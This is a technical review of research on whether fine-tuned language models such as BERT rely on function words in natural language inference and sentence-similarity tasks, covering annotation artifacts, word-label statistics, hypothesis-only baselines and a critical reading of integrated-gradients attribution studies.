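# Do fine-tuned language models rely on function words in inference and similarity tasks?

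## Function words, the two tasks and what attribution measures

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport", which all five annotators marked as entailment. A reader needs to know that soccer is a sport and that "males" here means men, but could do without "a", "with" and "are". "Some" is harder to do without, because replacing it with "no" would make the hypothesis contradict the premise.

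In a similarity task, the model grades how close two sentences are in meaning or decides whether they are paraphrases. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) illustrates a score of 2, on a scale from 0 to 5, with "They flew out of the nest in groups" and "They flew into the nest together". The verb and the noun are identical, and "in groups" means much the same as "together", so nearly all the difference in meaning comes from "out of" and "into". A reader who skipped these prepositions would take the sentences for paraphrases.

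Pretrained language models score well on standard tests of both tasks after further training on labelled examples. It is less clear which words they rely on to make their decisions. Some studies report that the models lean on articles, auxiliaries, punctuation and other small words, while others find that they rely mainly on nouns and verbs. Most of the central experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and used BERT, which Google released in 2018, or its close relatives, so the results may not hold for other models.

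### Where studies draw the line

Function words mainly mark grammar or logic and belong to small closed classes, such as articles, pronouns, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliaries and negation. Content words are nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs.

Function words mark grammar, but they can also affect meaning. Kim, Patel and colleagues (2019), in *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension*, altered sentences from existing datasets and had people judge the results. For example, "With a single jerk the man's head tore free" entails that the head tore free from a single jerk, but replacing "from" with "without" removes the entailment. They reasoned that if changing a single function word changes the label, the word must matter to the meaning. Articles were a partial exception. Swapping one "the" for "a" often changed what a sentence meant but seldom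 made it sound unnatural, so they tested articles by swapping all of them in sentences that had several. Quantifiers can also affect entailment. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, include a pair in which sympathy with "all those affected" by an accident entails sympathy with "a victim", but not the other way round. It would therefore be sensible, at least some of the time, for a model to rely heavily on "without" or "all", but heavy reliance on "the" would be harder to justify.

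Studies of this question define function words differently. *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "functional words", which include stop words, punctuation, numbers and the negations that annotators use to express contradiction. Stop words are very frequent words on a fixed list, in this case the one in NLTK, a widely used Python library for language processing. Such a list overlaps with the function words but also contains adverbs such as "very" and "now". *A Study on How Attention Scores in the BERT Model are Aware* (Jang, Byun and Shin, 2024) sorts words by part-of-speech tag instead. The two methods differ on several word classes that matter for inference.

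| Word class | Du and colleagues | Jang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, prepositions, conjunctions | functional | function |
| Personal pronouns | functional | content |
| Forms of "be", "have" and "do" | functional | content |
| "not" | functional | content |
| Numbers | functional | content |
| Punctuation | functional | on neither list |

"Not" is listed as a content word because NLTK's tagger treats it as an adverb, and Jang and colleagues count all adverbs as content words. The same tagger treats "no" as a determiner, so their scheme makes it a function word. *Does injecting linguistic structure into language models lead to better alignment* (2021) counts numbers, but not pronouns, as content words. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, use no fixed list. They refer to "non-task-related features", with stop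 words as the example, and their lists of top-scoring tokens also contain full stops and the special tokens that BERT's input format adds.

A figure for "function words" as a whole may therefore mean quite different things in two papers, so figures for individual word classes are more useful to compare where studies report them. In *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023) averaged importance scores separately for each part of speech. Pronouns were in the leading group with nouns and verbs, while determiners, conjunctions and prepositions scored lower. A single average for function words would have hidden this difference.

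### The datasets

Two corpora supply most of the inference pairs. SNLI, the Stanford corpus of Bowman and colleagues, has 570,152 pairs whose premises are mostly photo captions. For each caption, a crowdworker wrote one sentence that is definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) applied the same procedure to ten genres of written and spoken American English, from telephone calls to government reports, to collect the 433,000 pairs of MultiNLI. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses both corpora to evaluate large language models.

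For similarity, Quora Question Pairs (QQP) contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, labelled by whether they mean the same thing. The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) has the same kind of label for sentence pairs from online news. In the versions that Wang and colleagues use, MRPC has 3,700 training pairs and QQP has 364,000. TwitterPPDB contains 51,524 hand-labelled pairs from Twitter, according to *A Continuously Growing Dataset of Sentential Paraphrases* (2017). The Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B), which provides the graded scores, takes its sentences from news headlines, captions and inference data.

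Annotators wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI to fit a given label, so their habits of phrasing can correlate with the labels. Such a pattern is called an annotation artifact because it comes from how annotators wrote the examples and has nothing to do with the task. The questions in QQP were not written to fit a label.

A model can get a fair score on either task with little grammar. Williams and colleagues trained a simple model that represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, which discards word order. It correctly labelled 80.6 percent of SNLI test pairs and about 65 percent of MultiNLI pairs, where always choosing the most frequent label gives roughly 35 percent. For similarity, Cer and colleagues scored sentence pairs only by the words they share, and this baseline would have ranked 23rd among the 44 systems that entered every track of their 2017 competition. A high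 test score is therefore weak evidence of careful reading, but these results do not show that function words are dispensable, since words like "not" and "into" still count in both the sum and the overlap.

### Fine-tuning on a sentence pair

Fine-tuning is the further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. Before fine-tuning, BERT has already learned general regularities of English from a large body of text. To fine-tune it for inference, an engineer joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence, with a classification marker (CLS) at the front and a separator marker (SEP) after each sentence. The model turns each token into a vector. At each layer, self-attention recomputes each vector as a weighted mixture of the vectors at all positions. *Explicit Pairwise Word Interaction Modeling Improves Pretrained Transformers for English Semantic Similarity* (2019) stresses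 how unconstrained this is, since any word can attend to any other word in either sentence.

After the last layer, a small output layer converts the vector at the classification marker into a probability for each label or, for STS-B, into a single number. Training compares this output with the correct label and adjusts all the model's parameters together, as *BERT* (2018) describes, so the task can change how the network handles every word.

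Two features of this design make it hard to say which words the model uses. First, the markers are also tokens and can receive high scores, although they have no meaning in English. Second, after several layers of mixing, the vector at the position of "the" also holds information from its neighbours, so a score computed from late layers applies to a position in the sequence and only loosely to the word originally there.

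### A high score, a needed word and a misused word

An attribution method scores each word in an input by how much it contributed to a trained model's prediction. Gradient methods measure how sharply the output changes as a word's vector changes. Perturbation methods delete or mask words and compare the outputs. Some researchers use the attention weights as scores.

Attribution methods can disagree widely. Chen and colleagues compared four of them with a deletion test, which is meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which attribution scores reflect what the model actually used. The test removes the highest-scoring words, up to ten of them, and averages the fall in the probability of the predicted label. For a BERT model they had fine-tuned on one percent of SNLI, the average fall was 0.82 with sampled Shapley values, a perturbation method, and between 0.28 and 0.35 with the other three.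 A claim such as "the model relies on articles" could therefore depend as much on the choice of method as on the model.

Even a faithful attribution score does not show whether the model needs the word to reach its answer. One MultiNLI hypothesis is "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all", while according to the premise someone noticed and it was really funny. Even if "wasn't" gets the highest score, a model could well give the same answer with the second clause deleted, because the rest of the hypothesis still contradicts the premise. When two cues are redundant, both may score high without either being necessary.

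Finding out which words a model needs requires removing words and measuring its accuracy. Javorský and colleagues did this with small Transformer models they designed. They used importance scores from an inference model to remove the lowest-scoring 30 percent of tokens from both sentences of each paraphrase pair, then tested a separate paraphrase model on the remaining text. Its accuracy fell by 2.5 points from 85.1 percent, compared with 15.1 points when the same number of tokens was removed at random. Since determiners and prepositions tended to score low, many of them were presumably among the words that could be removed with little loss of accuracy. But this is an average over many pairs, and a few cases like the birds and the nest, where the answer depends on a preposition, would barely affect it. Deletion also leaves broken sentences unlike those the model was trained on, which may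 account for some of the lost accuracy.

A model that relies on a word may use it well or badly. Du and colleagues illustrate misuse with a MultiNLI pair in which the premise mentions raising national saving to 19 and the hypothesis puts it at 18 now. The correct label is contradiction, but their model answered entailment, and they trace the error to the number 18. In another of their examples, the premise says that a factual record gave important context for a legal question, and the hypothesis is that "the record gave no context regarding the legal question". The model correctly answered contradiction with full confidence, and they treat "no" as another suspect cue. But a careful reader would also base the answer on "no". The model may have ignored the premise and reacted to "no" alone, which would be a fault. Neither the high score nor the correct answer can show that it did.

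### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but fails where the data differ. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (2022), Du and colleagues explain that ordinary testing misses shortcuts because the training and test examples come from the same source. If some words occur more often with one label than with the others, a model that has learned only that association still does well on the test. It fails on out-of-distribution data, which are drawn from a different source or built by different rules. The survey lists skewed data, the models' architecture and the way they learn during training as suspected causes.

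Function words and shortcuts are different categories, though parts of the literature come close to equating them. Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *Learning Shortcuts*, observe that most work in the area does not separate spurious tokens from genuine ones. A function word such as "without" can be legitimate evidence, and a content word such as "sleeping" can be a shortcut. For example, one SNLI worker, given a caption about a man inspecting a uniform, wrote "The man is sleeping" as the false description, a sentence that would be false of many other photos too.

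Later research has also found shortcuts in larger models, and *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) reviews a growing number of these studies. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that openly available large models complete "An animal that cannot fly is a" with "bird". The negation does weaken their preference for the wrong answer, but certain attention modules still promote that answer. Disabling some of these modules largely restored the expected preference. The shortcut here is to give a function word too little weight, the opposite of the concern raised in the BERT studies.

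Whether fine-tuned models rely on function words involves three questions. The first is whether function words receive high attribution scores, the second is whether those scores reflect what the model uses, and the third is whether that use fails on new data. Average scores by word class can answer the first. The second requires intervention, either deleting words or planting a cue in the training data so that the researcher knows in advance what the model should have learned. The third requires data on which the cue no longer predicts the label, such as HANS and the MultiNLI hard set, two test sets on which models that depend on surface cues tend to lose accuracy.

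## Why function words can predict the label in training data

The crowdworkers who wrote hypotheses for SNLI and MultiNLI could quickly write all three by editing the premise, and each label lent itself to a different kind of edit. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis, "There are at least three people on a loading dock", leaves out who the people are and makes the number approximate. The neutral hypothesis adds a motive, that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family". In the contradiction, she is "not taking money for any of her sticks".

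Each kind of edit adds particular function words. Vague descriptions often start with "there are" and contain "some" or "at least". Invented motives and causes need "to", "for" or "because", and denials need "not", "no" or "nobody". Any single hypothesis may be a good example of its label, so these artifacts are visible only in counts over the whole corpus.

The SNLI instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example premise was "Two dogs are running through a field", with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailment and a sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick" as the neutral hypothesis. "Animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest signs of entailment in the corpus, and purpose clauses became typical of neutral hypotheses. But the example contradiction, "The pets are sitting on a couch", contains no negation, so the workers seem to have started using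 "nobody" and "not" on their own.

Sentence length differs between labels too. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens, while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. In 8.8 percent of entailed hypotheses, every word comes from the premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers often just deleted words from the premise. Longer sentences have room for more prepositions and conjunctions, so these words are probably more common in neutral hypotheses even where their meaning has little to do with the label.

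### Guessing the label without the premise

If the wording of a hypothesis reveals its label, a classifier should be able to predict the label without seeing the premise. Researchers call this kind of classifier a hypothesis-only baseline. Gururangan and colleagues built one with fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. It correctly labelled 67.0 percent of SNLI test hypotheses and 53.9 and 52.3 percent of those in the two MultiNLI test sets, compared with roughly 35 percent for always choosing the most frequent label.

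In the same year, *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reported similar results for a neural sentence encoder that saw only the hypothesis, with 69.0 percent accuracy on SNLI and about 55 percent on MultiNLI. The paper also tested this baseline on eight other inference datasets, in which nobody had written hypotheses to fit a label. On four of these, it did no better than always choosing the most frequent label, which supports the view that the writing procedure largely explains the results on SNLI and MultiNLI. Other causes are possible, because on one dataset generated from templates the baseline beat the most frequent label by 21 points, partly because some labels could be predicted from general knowledge, such as that experts are sentient and a campaign is not.

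### Which words give the label away

Gururangan and colleagues ranked the words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ]

This equals the logarithm of p(label | word) / p(label). It is zero when the label is equally common with or without the word, and positive when the label is more common with it. Poliak and colleagues used p(label | word) itself, the share of a word's occurrences that come with the label, and left out words that occurred fewer than five times. The table sorts examples from both studies and lists quantifiers such as "some" under function words.

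| Label | Function words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | some, (at) least | animal, instrument, outdoors, person |
| Neutral | because, most | tall, sad, popular, competition |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, never, nothing | sleeping, naked, cat, empty |

Only four of the thirty entries on the SNLI list of Poliak and colleagues are function words, namely "nobody", "no", "because" and "least". "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "no" occurred 31 times, 84 percent of them in contradictions. The content word "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88 percent of them in contradictions, and "cat" is on the list apparently because so many of the photos show dogs. "Alone" and "empty" are also content words, but they have much the same effect as a negation.

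The list contains no articles or auxiliaries, and the function words most strongly associated with a label are mostly negations. These rankings therefore give little reason to expect a model to rely on "the" or "is". They are a weaker guide to how useful a cue is across a whole corpus because, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, even the most predictive words are fairly rare.

### Weighting by frequency

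PMI takes no account of how often a word occurs. A word that appears once in the corpus gets the maximum score for whatever label it happened to come with. Local mutual information (LMI) corrects for this by multiplying PMI by the joint probability of word and label:

LMI(word, label) = p(word, label) × log [ p(label | word) / p(label) ]

The correction can be too strong. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 words and three equally common labels, so p(label) is 1/3. "The" occurs 30,000 times, 36 percent of them in examples labeled contradiction, and "nobody" occurs 300 times, 99 percent of them in such examples. The scores below use natural logarithms.

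| Word | Occurrences with the label | p(word, label) | PMI | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 10,800 | 0.0108 | 0.077 | 0.00083 |
| nobody | 297 | 0.000297 | 1.089 | 0.00032 |

LMI ranks "the" well above "nobody" for the contradiction label, although guessing "contradiction" whenever "the" appears would be right 36% of the time, hardly better than chance, compared with 99% for "nobody". The LMI score is still valid, because many weak hints can add up to more information than a few strong ones. But a function word can top an LMI list just because it is common, which matters for Du and colleagues' comparison of LMI with attribution scores.

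The same thing happens in the real corpus. Román Jaimes, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (preprint, December 2025), counted pairs of adjacent words in the SNLI training data. "In the" ranked first by LMI for contradiction, although only 42 percent of its 33,127 occurrences had that label. "Nobody is" ranked sixth, even though all 1,784 of its occurrences were labeled contradiction.

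Román Jaimes therefore replaced the joint frequency in the formula with its logarithm. "Nobody is" moved to first place, and "no one", "are no", "nobody has" and "is no" entered the top fifteen. For entailment, "a human" replaced "a man" in first place. The label is entailment in 93 percent of the 1,236 occurrences of "a human" and 37 percent of the 65,744 occurrences of "a man". In the invented example, the same formula gives "nobody" a score of about 6.2 and "the" about 0.7.

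He treats the frequent pairs that drop down the ranking as noise. That seems fair for "in the" and "a man", but less so for some others. "For a" topped the LMI list for the neutral label, and 68 percent of its 7,685 occurrences were neutral, twice the share expected by chance. Of the 10,653 occurrences of "there are", 65 percent were in entailments. Both pairs are ordinary function words with a real association with a label, and they fit the purpose clauses and vague descriptions that workers wrote. In "a human", however, the likely cue is "human", and the article is incidental.

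### Is every such correlation spurious?

These scores don't show whether a model should use the word. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a complex language task no single word should give any information about the label, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. Meaning depends on how words combine, and a competent reader would not decide that a hypothesis is false just from seeing "not" or "cat". They call a task a competency problem if no single word in it gives information about the label. They intend this as a standard for testing understanding, and accept that a system built only to sort film reviews may do well to use the word "amazing".

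They describe biased writing with a simple model. A worker draws examples from an unbiased pool with two labels and, when a certain word appears with the label the worker does not favour, rejects the example with probability r. The share of the word's occurrences that have the favoured label then rises from one half to 1/(2 − r), so rejecting half of the unwanted cases produces a share of two thirds. Collecting more examples in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but does not reduce it.

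Their statistical test asks whether a word's share of a label is further above the expected share than chance would explain:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the expected share (1/3 in SNLI) and n the number of times the word occurs. They divided a significance level of 0.01 by the 28,000 words in the vocabulary, which puts the threshold at a z of about 5. In the invented example, "nobody" scores 24.1 and "the" 9.8. "Nobody" now ranks higher, as intuition suggests, but both words exceed the threshold. A word that occurs 30,000 times needs a share of about 34.7 percent to reach it.

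This sensitivity reveals function words that PMI misses. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment. But a very frequent word can be statistically significant even when its bias is too small to help a model much.

Gardner and colleagues then tested whether models learn such biases. They gave a fine-tuned ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, a single word as either the premise or the hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to 50 words with the lowest. On average, the high-scoring words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a model trained on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues concede that a model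 may treat a word differently in a full sentence. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a bias from single words, but it does not show how much of that bias comes from function words, because the groups also included content words.

### Legitimate and spurious use of "not"

The strict view is hard to reconcile with words that change whether a sentence is true. In one test by Kim and colleagues, the hypothesis "This is not an uncommon issue we are facing" follows from "This is a common problem" but not from "This is not a common problem". A model that ignored "not" would fail on such pairs, and so would a model that answered "contradiction" whenever the word appeared. To get them right, a model has to work out what "not" applies to in both sentences.

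BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI labelled 65 percent of the negation pairs correctly, compared with 80 percent for individual human annotators and 40 percent for always choosing the most frequent label. The model scored 78 percent on quantifiers, against 87 for humans, and 52 percent on prepositions, against 77. These scores suggest that the model had some real knowledge of function words, but much less than people have.

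*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), a reply to *Competency Problems*, questions whether all correlations between words and labels should be treated alike. A word is informative if its presence changes the odds of a label. The label is invariant to the word if changing the word would not change the correct label. Correlations are most troubling when the word is informative but the label is invariant to it, because such correlations often fail to carry over to other kinds of text. "There are people on a dock" and "People are on a dock" should get the same label, so "there" should not affect a model's prediction. Replacing "nobody" with "somebody", however, usually changes the correct label. By this standard, the mild correlation between "there" and a label is a clearer fault than the very strong one for "nobody".

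*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes a similar distinction in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Punctuation is normally irrelevant to the label. Negation is often necessary, since the label would change without it, but it is not sufficient, because the label also depends on the rest of the pair. The paper argues that features like negation are more common in language tasks than features like punctuation. Training a model to give the same answer with and without "not" would therefore be a poor remedy. The model should instead learn that "not" alone does not determine the label.

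In a balanced dataset, "not" could occur equally often with every label, and so predict nothing by itself, but still be essential to the answer in each pair. The two positions disagree mainly over whether negation would correlate with contradiction without the crowdworkers. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, the correlation appears in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions.

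*WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) provides a partial check on whether crowdworkers' writing habits explain these correlations, because GPT-3 wrote most of its examples and people then labelled them. A hypothesis-only classifier reached 41.6 percent on this dataset, compared with 49.6 percent on a sample of MultiNLI of the same size. Most of the words that correlated with a label were different from those in MultiNLI, but "not" and "no" correlated with labels in both. The association may have a source beyond crowdworkers' habits, or GPT-3 may have copied those habits from the MultiNLI examples it was imitating.

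Deleting these examples would not solve the problem. If an engineer removed every contradiction that contains "no", the word would remain mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues note that this would create a new artifact in the opposite direction.

### What a hypothesis-only baseline leaves open

Without the premise, a hypothesis-only classifier can learn only from artifacts and general knowledge. A model trained on both sentences has other evidence and may not need the artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues nevertheless concluded that such models rely heavily on them, because accuracy was much lower on the test pairs that fastText, their hypothesis-only classifier, got wrong. The best of their three models, all older than BERT, scored 93.4 percent on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7 percent on the hard part. But a model that mostly ignored the premise would be unlikely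 to score 72.7 percent on the hard pairs, where fastText scores zero by construction. Some easy pairs may also be easy for reasons other than artifacts, for instance because a dog is obviously an animal.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) test the full model directly in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*. They take pairs that the model labels as entailment or contradiction, replace the premise with one from another randomly chosen pair, and count how often the prediction changes. An unrelated premise should make the correct answer neutral, and it did in all 50 MultiNLI cases they checked by hand. If the prediction stays the same, it was probably based on the hypothesis.

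On MultiNLI, 46.9 to 81.8 percent of predictions changed, depending on the model. BERT-base changed 74.6 percent of its predictions and the larger BERT only 64.3 percent. On RTE, where the label was much harder to predict from the hypothesis alone, every model changed at least 97 percent. But strong artifacts do not always lead models to ignore part of the input. In reading comprehension, where a model can also score well using only part of the input, models trained on the full input still changed more than 95 percent of their predictions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that the score of a partial-input baseline is a poor indicator of how a model trained on the full input behaves.

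They left SNLI out because its captions are too alike. With a randomly chosen premise, the correct label was neutral in only 70 percent of the cases they checked, since two captions about a man may well contradict each other. An earlier study by Srikanth and Rudinger, who wrote their altered examples by hand, included SNLI and found that RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, did not rely on the hypothesis alone.

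In MultiNLI, a sizeable minority of entailment and contradiction answers seem to come from the hypothesis alone. Swapping the whole premise cannot show which word in the hypothesis kept the answer unchanged. It could have been a function word such as "nobody" or a content word such as "sleeping".

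## Integrated gradients on BERT trained for MultiNLI

Du and colleagues used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to find out which words within a pair matter to BERT models they had trained on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In FEVER, the model classifies a piece of evidence as supporting a claim, refuting it or not settling the matter. Researchers who say that fine-tuned models rely on function words cite this study most often. Its main conclusions are that the models give much more weight to words with a high LMI for some label and that they learn shortcuts very early in training.

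### How the method scores a word

A gradient measures the effect of a small change in the input, so on its own it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 there and 0 at x = 0.

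Integrated gradients avoids this problem by measuring the gradient at many points. The researcher chooses a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, and moves from there to the real input in a straight line. The score of each input value is its distance from the baseline times the average gradient along the way:

IG(i) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂f(b + (k/m)(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ

Here x is the real input, b is the baseline, f is the output to be explained, and the sum runs over the steps k = 1 to m. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output rose. In general, given enough steps, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, a property called completeness.

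Du and colleagues used 50 steps and a baseline of zeros to explain the probability of the correct label. They scored every example in the training set, so their figures describe examples the model had already seen. The vector at each position has 768 values, and each value gets its own positive or negative score. They combined these into one score per word by taking the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares.

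The norm discards the sign of each score. Suppose a word's vector had only two values. If their scores were 0.3 and −0.3, the word would have no net effect on the label's probability, but its norm would be 0.42. If both scores were 0.1, the word would raise the probability by 0.2, but its norm would be only 0.14. A word with a high norm can therefore favour the correct label or count against it. The norms also no longer add up to the change in output, so they don't measure what share of a prediction a word accounts for.

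The all-zero baseline is also open to question. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that it is not a valid text, but defend it because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of zeros can represent a word with no importance. But Du and colleagues applied the method to the output of BERT's last layer. BERT rescales its vectors at the end of every layer, so an unimportant word need not have a short one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) instead uses the mask token as the baseline for a model trained to fill in masked text, because such a model has learned to treat the mask as missing information. BERT was also trained on masked words, so Du and colleagues could have made a similar choice.

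Another worry is that the points along the path do not correspond to real words, though this may matter little in practice. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found that a variant that stays close to real words brought no consistent improvement on RoBERTa.

Fifty steps is within the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues usually found sufficient, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system built from LSTMs, the kind of recurrent network that Du and colleagues added to BERT. Du and colleagues do not report comparing the sum of the signed scores with the change in output, which would show whether 50 steps were enough.

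### High-scoring words in the head

For each label, Du and colleagues ranked the words in the training set by LMI, which weights a word's association with a label by frequency. They called the top 5 percent the head of the distribution, having found that this threshold captured most of the shortcut words. The head usually contains stop words, punctuation, numbers and negations. They then counted how often the words with the highest attribution scores were in the head.

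| Words in the head | MultiNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| The top-scoring word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| Either of the top two | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Any of the top three | 66.0% | 31.4% |

They concluded that the models rely too much on words that co-occur with a label. But the word with the highest attribution was outside the head in three quarters of the MultiNLI examples and nearly nine tenths of the FEVER examples.

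The 25.3 percent rate should be compared with how often a randomly chosen word from the same examples would be in the head, but neither the main text nor the appendices give that figure. It could be well above 5 percent, even though the head is only 5 percent of the distinct words, because a few very frequent words make up a large part of any text. In eight MultiNLI hypotheses that Du and colleagues print as examples, 33 of the 62 words, not counting punctuation, are stop words, numbers or negations.

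The share of words in the head is probably lower than 33 in 62, since a word can be in the head for one label and not for another. But if it is more than about a quarter in a typical MultiNLI example, the top word is in the head less often than a randomly picked word would be. For FEVER, that threshold is about one word in nine. Random scores could produce much of the pattern. With 30 percent of the words in the head, they would give roughly 30, 51 and 66 percent for the three MultiNLI figures.

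The published figures also allow a comparison between the top two words, though the following calculation is not in the paper. The top word is in the head in 25.3 percent of MultiNLI examples, and at least one of the two is in 51.3 percent, so the second word alone is in the head in 26.0 percent. The top word is outside the head in 74.7 percent of examples, and the second is inside it in about 35 percent of those (26.0/74.7), which is more than the 25.3 percent for the top word. The same calculation for FEVER gives 18 percent, compared with 10.8 percent for the top word. If the highest scores went preferentially to words in the head, one would expect the top word to be there most often.

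The 35 percent applies only to examples whose top word is outside the head, and these may differ from the rest. Over all examples, the second word is in the head at least 26.0 percent of the time, which might be only slightly more often than the top word. The calculation also doesn't give the chance rate, so both words could be in the head more often than low-scoring words.

Du and colleagues could reply that chance is the wrong standard. In their view, words in the head carry little information for the task, so a good model should give them low scores, and finding one among the top three in two thirds of the examples is bad enough. This reply is fair if the head consists of such words and the scores measure the model's use of them, but both assumptions are doubtful.

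### Negations and articles in one group

The counts don't distinguish "the" from "not". Du and colleagues give "only" as an example of a shortcut word that received the highest scores. They print a pair with the premise "Hellenistic and Roman periods" and the hypothesis "only the Hellenistic period", which the model labeled a contradiction. Without "only", nothing in the hypothesis would conflict with the premise, so a careful reader would rely on the word too.

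The evidence that BERT relies on auxiliaries for inference is weaker than it may seem. Du and colleagues cite earlier evidence that cues such as "not", "do" and "is" largely explain BERT's performance on inference, and *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* repeats the claim. But the evidence on "do" and "is" comes from a 2019 study by Niven and Kao of a different task, in which the model picks the assumption that links a reason to a claim.

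*DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with Du as last author, reports figures for individual words. The researchers scored the words of MultiNLI examples in much the same way, kept the three highest-scoring words of each example and computed LMI among these words only. The table shows their results, multiplied by 1,000.

| Label | Words with the highest LMI |
|---|---|
| Entailment | the (8.88), and (2.65), can (1.25), many (0.93), good (0.89), great (0.58) |
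| Contradiction | not (22.7), no (22.3), never (11.7), don (3.87), didn (2.63), cannot (1.23) |

All six words for contradiction are negations ("don" and "didn" come from the tokenizer splitting "don't" and "didn't"). "The" is in the table because it was among the top three words in many examples, so articles do sometimes get high scores. But "the" may rank first for entailment mainly because it is so common.

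Li and colleagues also trained a model to give similar predictions with and without the high-scoring words. In one variant, they stopped masking words in the top ten for both labels, which they considered uninformative. Accuracy stayed at 84.5 percent on MultiNLI and 78.8 percent on its hard set, and rose from 68.6 to 68.9 percent on HANS. If dependence on these frequent words had been a large part of the problem, leaving them unmasked should have made the method less effective.

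They concede that some of the high-scoring words may be genuinely important. The suspect words are also not all function words. In their example, the premise is "Sweeney we are flying low" and the hypothesis is that "we" are flying low to the ground. The original model mislabelled the pair, and the name "Sweeney" had the highest score.

### Scores for positions, not words

Du and colleagues added a classification head to BERT, made up of a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sequence in both directions, followed by a pooling step and two small layers. They computed integrated gradients only through this head, with BERT's output vectors as the input, so they did not trace the gradients back to the words themselves.

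After twelve layers of self-attention, the vector at each position contains information from other words. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimates that, after BERT's first layer, a typical word contributes 30.6 percent of the vector at its own position, and reports strong mixing from the third layer on. A high score at "the" may therefore reflect the next noun or a comparison between the two sentences.

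The same work also offers some support for the scores. It found that a word generally still contributes more to the vector at its own position than any other single word does, and that the word's identity can often be recovered from that vector. The word at that position is therefore usually the best choice if each vector must be matched to a single word, although the other words combined may contribute more.

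An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that context matters a great deal. They trained a small classifier on 2,000 MultiNLI examples, giving it only BERT's vectors for the three highest-scoring words in each. It labelled 97.25 percent of a separate sample correctly. They take this as evidence that a few shortcut words are enough to predict the label.

Three words can hardly contain that much information, since the best hypothesis-only model of Elazar and colleagues used every word of the hypothesis and reached only 61.7 percent on MultiNLI. More likely, the vectors already contained an answer that BERT had computed from the whole pair. The way the words were chosen may also have helped, since Li and colleagues used the correct label to choose them, and both samples came from data on which they had trained BERT.

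The added head may also have changed the model's behaviour. Du and colleagues note that their BERT did worse on new data than versions with a simpler head, and suspect that the LSTM worsened shortcut learning. Their model scored 52.2 percent on HANS, compared with 62.4 percent for the ordinary BERT-base in Li and colleagues' comparison. Its attribution scores might therefore not be typical of BERT.

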